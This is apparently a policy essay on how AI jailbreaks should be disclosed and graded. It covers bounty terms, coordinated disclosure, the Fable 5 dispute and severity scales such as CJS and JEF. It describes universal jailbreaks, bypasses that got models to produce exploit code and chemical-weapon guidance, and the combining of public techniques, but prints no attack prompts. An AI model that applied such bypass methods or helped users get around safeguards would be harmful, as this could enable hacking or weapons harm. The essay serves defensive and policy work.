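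Honest users gain more from Anthropic's list of benign and prohibited uses. It classes taking malicious software apart to see how it works as benign and writing it as prohibited, so a security analyst who is blocked from examining a virus can tell that the block was a mistake and has grounds to report it. Someone blocked while planning an authorised test break-in can tell that the block was intended and that rewording the request probably isn't worth the time. The list also names subjects that these classifiers don't cover, including fraud, cheating in games and getting past tests meant to keep out bots, though other classifiers block some of them. Anthropic warns that the rules may change.

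The company also publishes its *system prompts*, the standing instructions its chat apps give the model before a conversation. People used to try to trick chatbots into revealing these. Anthropic now doesn't consider such tricks a security risk and doesn't try to prevent them. A safeguard that relied on the system prompt staying secret would be weak, since one successful trick would reveal the prompt to everyone.

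## What should be published when a safeguard is broken?

A company decides how much to reveal about its own safeguards but has less control over what an outsider publishes after breaking one. Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it online, report it to one or more companies, sell it, or keep it to themselves. Software researchers have faced the same choice for decades, and many have settled on *coordinated disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay.

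### How coordinated disclosure works in software

The finder sends the software's maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The maker confirms it, writes a fix and releases an update. The finder then publishes, so that users know why they should install the update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. If the flaw affects several products, or the maker doesn't reply, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has passed reports to affected companies since 1988.

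Without a deadline for publication, a maker could leave a flaw unfixed for years while the finder kept quiet. Anthropic, which uses Claude to search for flaws in other people's software, sets such deadlines in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It aims to publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and all others after 45, or earlier if a patch comes out. From January 2027, these limits replace a 90-day deadline. A maker who is making progress can get another 14 days, but if attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. After a patch, Anthropic generally waits 30 more days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

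A deadline doesn't guarantee a fix. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. The true share may be higher, since Anthropic won't hear of every fix, but AI can find flaws faster than many maintainers can repair them.

### How a jailbreak differs

A programmer can often repair a software flaw by changing a few lines and check that it is gone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that flaws in machine learning are harder to locate because these systems learn from data instead of following logic a programmer wrote. A company that retrains a classifier to block one jailbreak can test variations of it, but can't show that every variation will fail. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, some still worked.

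A jailbreak is easier to deal with than a software flaw in one respect, because a chatbot's users have nothing to install. The extra 30 days that Anthropic allows after a software patch would therefore serve no purpose if only one company's chatbot were affected.

Often, though, the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". If a jailbreak works on eight chatbots and the finder publishes it as soon as one is fixed, attackers can use it on the other seven. If anyone can download a model, no fix will reach every copy.

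A jailbreak is also harder to describe safely than a software flaw. A notice about a software flaw can identify the program to update without explaining how to attack it. But a jailbreak may be a single sentence, and anyone who understands the idea behind it may be able to write their own version. The finder can still publish which safeguard failed, how many queries it took, what they cost and how useful the answers were. Outsiders could then judge how worried to be without learning how to repeat the attack.

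### Four positions

Some people favour publishing at once. The security expert Bruce Schneier has long argued that software companies fix flaws mainly because researchers make them public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, note that many jailbreakers already post their findings on X, and that people who publish without warning may want attention, revenge or a quick fix. Wanting a quick fix is the best of these reasons, but anyone can use the jailbreak until the fix arrives. A fix may take a day if the company has an automated process like Sangfor's, but it took more than two weeks for Fable 5 in June.

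Coordinated disclosure has official support in Britain. The National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute adapted the practice from software security to AI safeguards in *From bugs to bypasses*, which the institute published. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, both bodies think bounty programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic could strengthen safeguards, just as disclosure has made software more secure. Professional Security reports that their suggested principles draw partly on the institute's work judging a Gray Swan competition.

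OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks only if the finder signs a confidentiality agreement. This stops the finder from publishing before the company has a fix. It can also cover material that stays dangerous afterwards, such as a detailed answer about building a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept both reasons for confidentiality, but object that the agreements cover far more.

Google, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, considers disclosure programmes the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI once took a similar view. In 2023 it excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It directed people to a separate form instead.

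Although Google is right that no single repair will end jailbreaks, Peng and colleagues' work suggests that companies can often block a particular jailbreak and similar ones quickly, but only if someone tells them about it. Google asks users to report bad answers through its product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found a "thumbs-down" button that gave no acknowledgement and a legal form with no promise of action. They couldn't use either to explain how a jailbreak worked, which Google's engineers would need to know.

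### What the bounty programmes allow

The terms vary widely, even within one company.

| Programme | Jailbreaks it accepts | Top reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (private) | Universal ones | $50,000 | Nothing without consent |
| OpenAI, safety (public) | None | No jailbreak reward | No jailbreak terms |
| Anthropic, weapons (private) | Universal ones | $25,000 in 2025 | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
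| Anthropic, Fable 5 hacking (public) | Hacking ones | Unpaid | Findings, once Anthropic agrees the timing |

In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the temporary programme ongoing. Applicants still need OpenAI's approval and must sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required participants to find one prompt that got answers to all five test questions without triggering moderation, and its confidentiality agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

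OpenAI pays more for other kinds of flaw. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional critical finding can now earn more than three times the jailbreak reward. The UK institute's team spent months on its attack. A researcher who did the same with a one in ten chance of success would expect to earn $5,000 from the biology bounty, so the programme probably attracts people who are already interested in the problem.

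The public programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers a different part of its defences. It accepts reports of ways to evade bans, defeat controls on automation or manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide which accounts to trust. Someone can therefore use this programme to report a way to keep probing after a ban, but not to report a jailbreak they found by probing.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that stop participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent. Anthropic launched a far more open hacking programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website for reporting flaws. Anyone can join without a confidentiality agreement,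 and participants may tell other companies whose models have the same weakness.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains this difference better than the danger does, because Anthropic opened the hacking programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5. The timing supports them, but there is also a reason to be stricter about biology. A software maker can patch a flaw faster than anyone can protect people against a new virus. This justifies keeping harmful answers secret permanently, but not hiding the fact that a jailbreak once existed.

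### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave want changed

Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards for developers and governments. Both would benefit if people who find jailbreaks got better terms, but their complaints don't rest only on their own experience.

They complain first that researchers often have nowhere to report flaws. A wider survey, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Google's bounties exclude jailbreaks and that Meta's are limited to privacy and security.

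An email address for reporting jailbreaks may not help much. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, the maker of Grok, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. He and Gleave suggest that some companies may prefer not to keep records of such reports, because a victim's lawyers could later use them to show that the company knew about the danger.

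They also argue that a researcher outside the bounties has no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak to a developer. That is slightly too strong for Anthropic, which invites anyone to email it about jailbreaks. But its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and its bounty policy for security flaws both exclude adversarial testing of its models, and the bounty policy gives a different email address. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow the bounty policy, but someone who emails a jailbreak can't be sure that the promise covers them.

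Their objection to the confidentiality agreements is strongest when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because the agreements don't clearly allow the finder to tell the other companies. A researcher who sells a jailbreak to OpenAI for $50,000 might have to stay silent while the same jailbreak works on Gemini or Grok. A company can easily avoid this, as Anthropic does with its bounty for security flaws, which leaves researchers free to report similar flaws elsewhere.

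Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its safeguards withstand attack has a reason to count fewer reports as successful jailbreaks. Anthropic may have been right to dismiss all 11 of Trajectory Labs' candidate jailbreaks, but an outside researcher who disagreed with a decision like that would have had nobody to appeal to.

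Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their grading criteria, let an independent expert hear appeals, and accept reports all year. OpenAI made its biology programme ongoing a month before their essay appeared, but admission is still selective.

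For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would accept jailbreaks from anyone whose identity it had checked. It would grade each jailbreak, notify all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to respond. The finder would then get public credit and a reward funded by the companies. The clearing house would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

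A clearing house would pass a researcher's findings to a second company when the researcher can't. It would also hold working jailbreaks for every major model in one place, making it a target for thieves and spies. It could reduce that risk by deleting the attack text once the companies had received it. It could do less about a company that ignored its messages, unless it was willing to publish something when the deadline passed.

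### What people do now

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is the closest thing to a clearing house. In April 2025, it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a notice about two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on many chatbots. The notice lists eight services affected by the first and seven by the second, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CERT/CC told most of the companies 50 days before publication, but it told Meta only 38 days before and X only 17.

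CERT/CC outlined the two jailbreaks and rated them low in severity on their own. It reported that various vendors had changed their services in response. But of the seven companies in its contact list, only DeepSeek had a statement on record, arguing that the problem was an ordinary jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's design. CERT/CC marked it as "unknown" whether the other six were affected. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the notice which chatbots were still vulnerable, the main information a software notice should provide.

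In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. The tool makes reporting easier, but companies can still decline to respond, as the 2025 notice suggests many did.

The UK AI Security Institute handled its automated attack differently. It told Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing, then described the general approach but withheld the code, the attack text and some details of the method. Since better classifiers alone may not stop the attack, waiting for a complete fix could have meant never publishing. Other companies needed to know that they should watch for patterns across queries, and they could learn this without the attack text. Withholding the details probably also slows imitators, since the attack is hard to reproduce even with help.

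Outside testers can also find a weakness before the public can use the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that rarely refused requests about evading biological screening when its separate classifiers were turned off. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and a week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The model came out on November 17, and SecureBio published its account on December 2. Publication carried little risk because versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout. Readers learned that one layer had been weak and that OpenAI had repaired it.

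Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates AI systems, decides how to disclose a flaw partly by its type. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, treats universal jailbreaks and serious hacking or biology weaknesses as *security vulnerabilities*. Transluce generally tells the developer about these first, and usually won't delay publication by more than 60 days unless both agree to. It treats most other problems, such as flattery, manipulation or harm to users' mental health, as *behavioural flaws*, and decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. Publishing these flaws at once may help people choose a safer product, and gives criminals little they can use.

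The distinction is sensible, but a flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it has a specific, feasible fix, and some universal jailbreaks may not have one. Read literally, the policy would treat the jailbreaks that are hardest to fix as behavioural flaws, for which advance warning is optional. Transluce has a separate exception for information that would do more harm than good, especially about models that nobody can patch, and would presumably apply it to these jailbreaks. It may also skip the warning for developers who retaliate against researchers or offer them no legal protection, which gives companies a reason to improve their terms.

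Binding agreements with developers also override Transluce's policy, and Transluce has since made one. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire would work inside the company as embedded assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A month earlier, Anthropic had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. Embedded evaluators may learn of failures that no outsider would see. Redacting attack details does little harm, but the right to redact does much more if a company can use it to hide the fact that a safeguard failed.

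Some people decide for themselves to withhold a jailbreak, as a well-known jailbreaker said he was doing in July 2026. Such an announcement gives other attackers little to copy, but nobody can check it, and AI companies can't fix the weakness unless the jailbreaker tells them more.

### Will someone else find the same flaw?

Whether to publish a jailbreak depends heavily on whether other people would find it anyway. Publishing one that nobody else would find gives attackers a new tool. But if several attackers probably have the jailbreak already, keeping it secret protects very little, and the company needs to act quickly.

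Two studies from 2017 measured how often software flaws are rediscovered. Ablon and Bogart, at the RAND Corporation, examined about 200 flaws that their finders had kept private, and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 flaws in products including browsers and phone software, and estimated the figure at 15% to 20%. The difference may come partly from the samples, since people who keep flaws for later use will prefer ones that are hard to find.

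If rediscovery happens at a steady rate, a 90-day delay carries a risk of about 1.4% that someone else finds the flaw, using the RAND figure, or 4% to 5% using the higher ones. Waiting therefore adds little risk for most software flaws. The risk is probably higher for jailbreaks, because so many people look for them and share ideas. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, so some of the people looking intend serious harm.

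When two teams test the same safeguard, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws exist. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 30 findings imply a total of about 100:

$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100.$$

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Together the teams know of $40 + 30 - 12 = 58$ flaws, which leaves about 42 that neither has found.

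Now suppose the company fixes all 58. A third team as good as the second would find about 13 of the remaining 42, and its chance of finding none would be about one in three million. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would therefore be almost as likely to succeed as before. If only two flaws remained, the same team would miss both about half the time. Reporting and fixing individual flaws thus works much better for a safeguard that has few flaws.

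The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Suppose there are 20 easy flaws and 200 hard ones. The first team finds 80% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones, while the second finds 60% and 9%. The teams still find 40 and 30, with about 12 in common, but the true total is 220. The estimate can also be too high, for example if the teams deliberately look in different places and so find fewer of the same flaws.

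Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. In those two models, publishing one more jailbreak would give a determined attacker little that they couldn't find themselves, and fixing one would achieve little. But dozens of these combinations could exploit the same weakness, in which case one retrained classifier might stop them all.

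Their essay gives no count for the other two models. If those models had few or no universal jailbreaks, a new one would be far more valuable to an attacker, and reporting it privately would do more good.

A finder can often judge which case applies from how hard the search was. In the example with easy and hard flaws, the second team would find an easy flaw 60% of the time and a hard one only 9% of the time. Someone who got past a safeguard in an afternoon by combining two public tricks should assume that others have done it too. They should report it at once and set a short deadline. They can soon tell the public that the safeguard is weak, without printing the prompt. The UK institute had more reason to think that few others would soon find its attack, so it could give the companies time and withhold the details.

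Outsiders could better estimate how many jailbreaks remain to be found if they knew how often two people report the same one. Confidentiality agreements prevent participants from comparing their lists, but the companies receive the reports and can count the duplicates. Anthropic already has to identify duplicates in its bounty for security flaws, because it pays only the first person to report each flaw. If Anthropic and OpenAI published the number of duplicate jailbreak reports, outsiders could improve their estimates without attackers learning how to find the remaining jailbreaks.

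## How is the seriousness of a bypass judged?

The harm a jailbreak could do determines how long its finder should wait before publishing it and how fast a company should fix it. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this so sharply that everyone lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was one of several technology leaders who raised security concerns the week the model was released, according to a Reuters source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received the order to cut off foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, and switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CNAS notes that the US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. The government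 lifted the controls on June 30.

The government's public case was short. Officials described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS adds that they acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and take the model offline. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centred on *proofs of concept*, short programs that show a flaw can be exploited. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the underlying worry that a model people can trick into helping with hacking is a national security risk in the wrong hands.

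In its first response, reported in The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed minor, already public flaws. It warned that recalling models for findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

By the next day, Anthropic had received Amazon's report and shared it with Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles. She wrote in a post for Luta Security that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Turning the model's output into test scripts took several manual steps. According to Fortune (2026), she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She said in Axios'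 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line".

The two sides could both have described the same script accurately. A script that triggers a flaw lets a defender check that a patch works, but it also shows an attacker how to use the flaw on a machine without the patch. Anthropic called this routine defensive work, but it also lists writing exploits among the uses Fable 5 should block, so the government had some reason for alarm.

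Anthropic's best evidence was its test of eight weaker models, all of which produced the same demonstration code as Fable 5. One of them, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, and an export control does little good if foreigners can get the same help elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a security expert who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings weren't unique to Anthropic's models.

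But the test covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. With the same bypass and more difficult code, Fable 5 might have found flaws that the weaker models couldn't. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos 5. A more convincing test would have been to try the bypass on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 could find, and count how many Fable 5 then revealed.

### Four axes and a floor

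In July, Anthropic published a draft of the *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only hacking and has five levels, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
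|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools do as well | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many hacking tasks it works on | A single flaw | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
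| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The first axis concerns skill at hacking, and the third concerns skill at prompting AI models. A jailbreak can therefore score high on one and low on the other. Unreliable output reduces the capability gain. If only two of the 100 flaws a model reports are real, the attacker needs the expertise to pick them out.

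The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. SecurityBrief UK gives two of Anthropic's examples: a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and an attack drawn from ordinary database tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the harm. For example, if each point triples it, a jailbreak that scores two points higher on one axis and one point higher on another does $3^2 \times 3^1 = 3^3 = 27$ times as much harm. A zero on breadth or discoverability makes a jailbreak less serious without cancelling the other scores.

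Capability gain is the exception, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. A jailbreak with full marks on the other three axes is therefore CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but its total is only three points below the maximum if its capability gain is 1. The June dispute was about this part of the scale. Amazon's bypass was easy to find, and Anthropic's test suggests that its capability gain was zero or close to it. Whether the gain was zero or slightly higher could change the level more than anything else the two sides disagreed about.

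The grader can set the final level above the provisional level but not below it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous in itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; nobody can fix the jailbreak soon; or it becomes worse in combination with other open findings. This rule prevents a developer from arguing the level down after the calculation, but the developer can still choose low scores for the four axes used to calculate it.

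### The same finding at different dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, software that many Java programs use to keep logs. The flaw became public in December 2021. It scored 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for rating software flaws (Beraud, 2024).

Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before anyone else. No existing tool would have found the flaw, so the capability gain would be large. If the jailbreak worked only for this one flaw, its breadth would be zero. But the grader could still raise the final level, because an unknown critical flaw in such widely used software is dangerous however narrow the jailbreak is.

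Now suppose someone uses the same technique on the same model today. The model gives the same answer, but every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Log4Shell's CVSS score of 10 describes how bad the flaw is, whereas CJS describes how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do.

A CJS level therefore needs a date. The same jailbreak of Fable 5 will become less serious as freely available models catch up. The floor doesn't prevent this, because it applies within one assessment, and a later assessment can start from new scores. The level can also rise without anyone improving the jailbreak. If the technique still works on Fable 5's successor, and the successor can find flaws that no other model can, the capability gain goes up.

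Measuring against other tools can understate a jailbreak's seriousness when several companies' safeguards are weak. Suppose attackers can easily jailbreak a rival model that is as good at hacking as Fable 5. If graders count that model as an available tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds nothing and gets CJS-0. By the same reasoning, so does a jailbreak of the rival model. Both jailbreaks would look harmless, even though attackers would lose a great deal if the companies fixed both. Graders can avoid this by comparing the jailbroken model only with what other models do when their safeguards work.

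### One jailbreak on three scales

CNAS proposed its own four axes while Fable 5 was still offline:

- *Universality* is how many requests the jailbreak works for, from one prompt to many across several subjects.
- *Depth* is whether it works for one answer, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out on its own.
- *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting material is, and whether people could get it elsewhere.
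- *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

CNAS doesn't combine its axes into one number. They are meant for government officials who have to choose a response, from asking for a patch to cutting off public access.

0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, does calculate a number. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* uses this formula:

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD).$$

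$BV$ is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak works on, and $BM$ is the share of tested models it works on. 0DIN caps the number of companies at five and the number of models at 31. $RT$, or retargetability, is the share of tested subjects the jailbreak works for, and $FD$, or fidelity, is the average quality of the answers. All four run from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on models from three of five companies, on seven of ten models and for two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity. It scores 6.95 out of 10.

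Suppose a specialist team spends three months finding a jailbreak for Fable 5. The jailbreak gets the model to carry out almost any hacking task, better than any public tool can, and it works on the first try. It doesn't work on other subjects or other models. The team tells only Anthropic.

| | CJS | CNAS | JEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to an attacker | Capability gain: 4, the maximum | Unlocks: highest | Fidelity: 0.95 |
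| Range | Breadth: full marks | Universality: one subject; depth: long tasks | Companies: 1 of 5; models: 1 of 31; retargetability: 0 |
| Effort once known | Ease: full marks | No separate axis | Not scored |
| Who can get it | Discoverability: 0 | Diffusion: one expert team | Not scored |
| Result | Full marks except for discoverability | No total | 3.4 out of 10 |

The score of 3.4 is $10 \times (0.05 + 0.005 + 0 + 0.285)$. Retargetability is zero because the jailbreak can't be adapted to other subjects. This jailbreak scores about half as much as 0DIN's example, even though that example might only produce material that anyone can find in a library. 0DIN doesn't consider whether the material is available elsewhere. It also gives equal weight to each of its five standard subjects, which are two illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax and the text of a Harry Potter book.

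The formula helps 0DIN decide which techniques to pay for. A technique that works on many companies' models affects more of 0DIN's customers or readers than one that works on a single model. But the formula would be a poor guide for a government deciding whether to take a model offline.

If the team then posts the jailbreak online, its discoverability rating on the CJS scale rises from zero to the maximum, and its diffusion rating on CNAS's scale also rises to the maximum, but its JEF score stays at 3.4.

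### Severity that depends on a secret

The seriousness of a jailbreak depends partly on who knows about it. If it is already on a public forum, the company needs to respond right away. If only one trusted team knows about it, the company has time to build a fix that doesn't block thousands of harmless requests.

Anthropic's draft rates a jailbreak as more severe if the finder publishes the technique and less severe if the finder keeps it private. A company could therefore lower a jailbreak's score by persuading the finder to sign a confidentiality agreement, without improving the safeguard.

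The draft also has two conflicting rules for a jailbreak that is easy to find but still secret. It gives full marks to a technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public", and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's bypass could have fitted both descriptions in June, because Amazon was a trusted partner and the bypass was easy to find. I think ease should take priority, because other people could find the same bypass even if Amazon kept it secret.

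A low discoverability score may also be out of date before anyone notices. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that someone else finds the jailbreak. The chance that nobody else has found it after $t$ weeks is $0.98^t$, which falls to one half after about eight months and to 35% after a year. At 5.7% a year, the lowest estimate for software flaws, the chance after a year would still be 94%. The company can't easily tell which case it is in, since a successful jailbreak looks like an ordinary conversation in its records.

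Discoverability is harder to score when an attack is only partly published. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack took months to develop, which suggests a score near zero before publication. Discoverability clearly rose when the institute published the general approach without the code, but probably not by much, because the attack was still hard to reproduce. AI agents that can work out the missing details would increase it further, even if nothing more were published.

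Publishing the score can itself help attackers. An attacker who reads "Capability gain 4, discoverability 0" learns that a very valuable technique exists and that few people have it. They still have to find it, but they know the search is worth the effort. A company can avoid this by giving the full scores to government officials first and to the public after a fix.

CVSS separates a flaw's basic score from adjustments for what attackers are currently doing with it. Anthropic could do something similar, because its first two axes describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker and the other two describe how quickly it could cause real harm. If it published a separate total for each pair, a dangerous jailbreak would still have a high first total while it was secret. The company could recheck the second total every month, or whenever it hears of a leak.

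### Developers as graders

At present, the developer whose safeguard failed usually chooses the scores on the scale. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, has little influence over the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers contest how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

Outsiders often can't check the developer's judgement. When the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic replied that some of the answers in the screenshots hadn't come from Fable 5. It said the rest contained only general information that was already public, as SecurityWeek reports. The first claim is plausible because blocked requests go to a weaker model, but only Anthropic has the records needed to check it.

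Anthropic's test of Amazon's finding is easier to check because outsiders can also use most of the models it tested, though they would need Amazon's examples to repeat the test. CNAS's proposal would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations of it on several companies' models, and decide how severe it is. Government graders could instead overrate severity, because officials may expect more blame for letting a dangerous model stay online than for taking a harmless one offline.

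The best reply to the objection about self-grading is that developers and governments already judge severity, but without a common scale. In June, Anthropic talked about a narrow jailbreak and the government talked about a trusted partner, and neither side addressed the other's claim. With scores on four axes, the government could have accepted that the bypass was narrow and asked Anthropic to prove that it provided no capability gain.

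A second case a month later shows how inconsistent decisions can look when they are improvised. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release, including some that worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits. *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the institute often needed only hours to find them, though OpenAI had given it access that ordinary users don't have. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks and published the finding on July 9, the same day it released the model. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

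These jailbreaks would score much higher than Amazon's for breadth, and probably higher for capability gain. They might score lower for discoverability because of the privileged access. OpenAI also had the chance to respond before the public could use its model, whereas Anthropic's model was already in use. There may have been good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but without scores, outsiders had to guess those reasons.

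A shared scale wouldn't have solved every problem in June. Anthropic says it had only verbal evidence when the order arrived, and nobody can score a jailbreak properly from a verbal description. Two honest graders may also disagree, and if they differ by one point on every axis, their totals can differ by four. Publishing the score for each axis, with reasons, would at least show where graders disagree, and independent graders could score the same jailbreaks to measure how often they disagree.

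Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let the government test the safeguards built in response. It also says it will start countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. Because the company waits for confirmation, whoever grades the jailbreak has a lot of influence over how quickly it acts.

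In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS. Its factors include capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026). These closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. Anthropic hadn't named OpenAI as a partner in June, but both belong to the forum, so the largest American developers may end up using the same terms. They would still be grading their own products' failures unless they agreed to let someone else check the scores.
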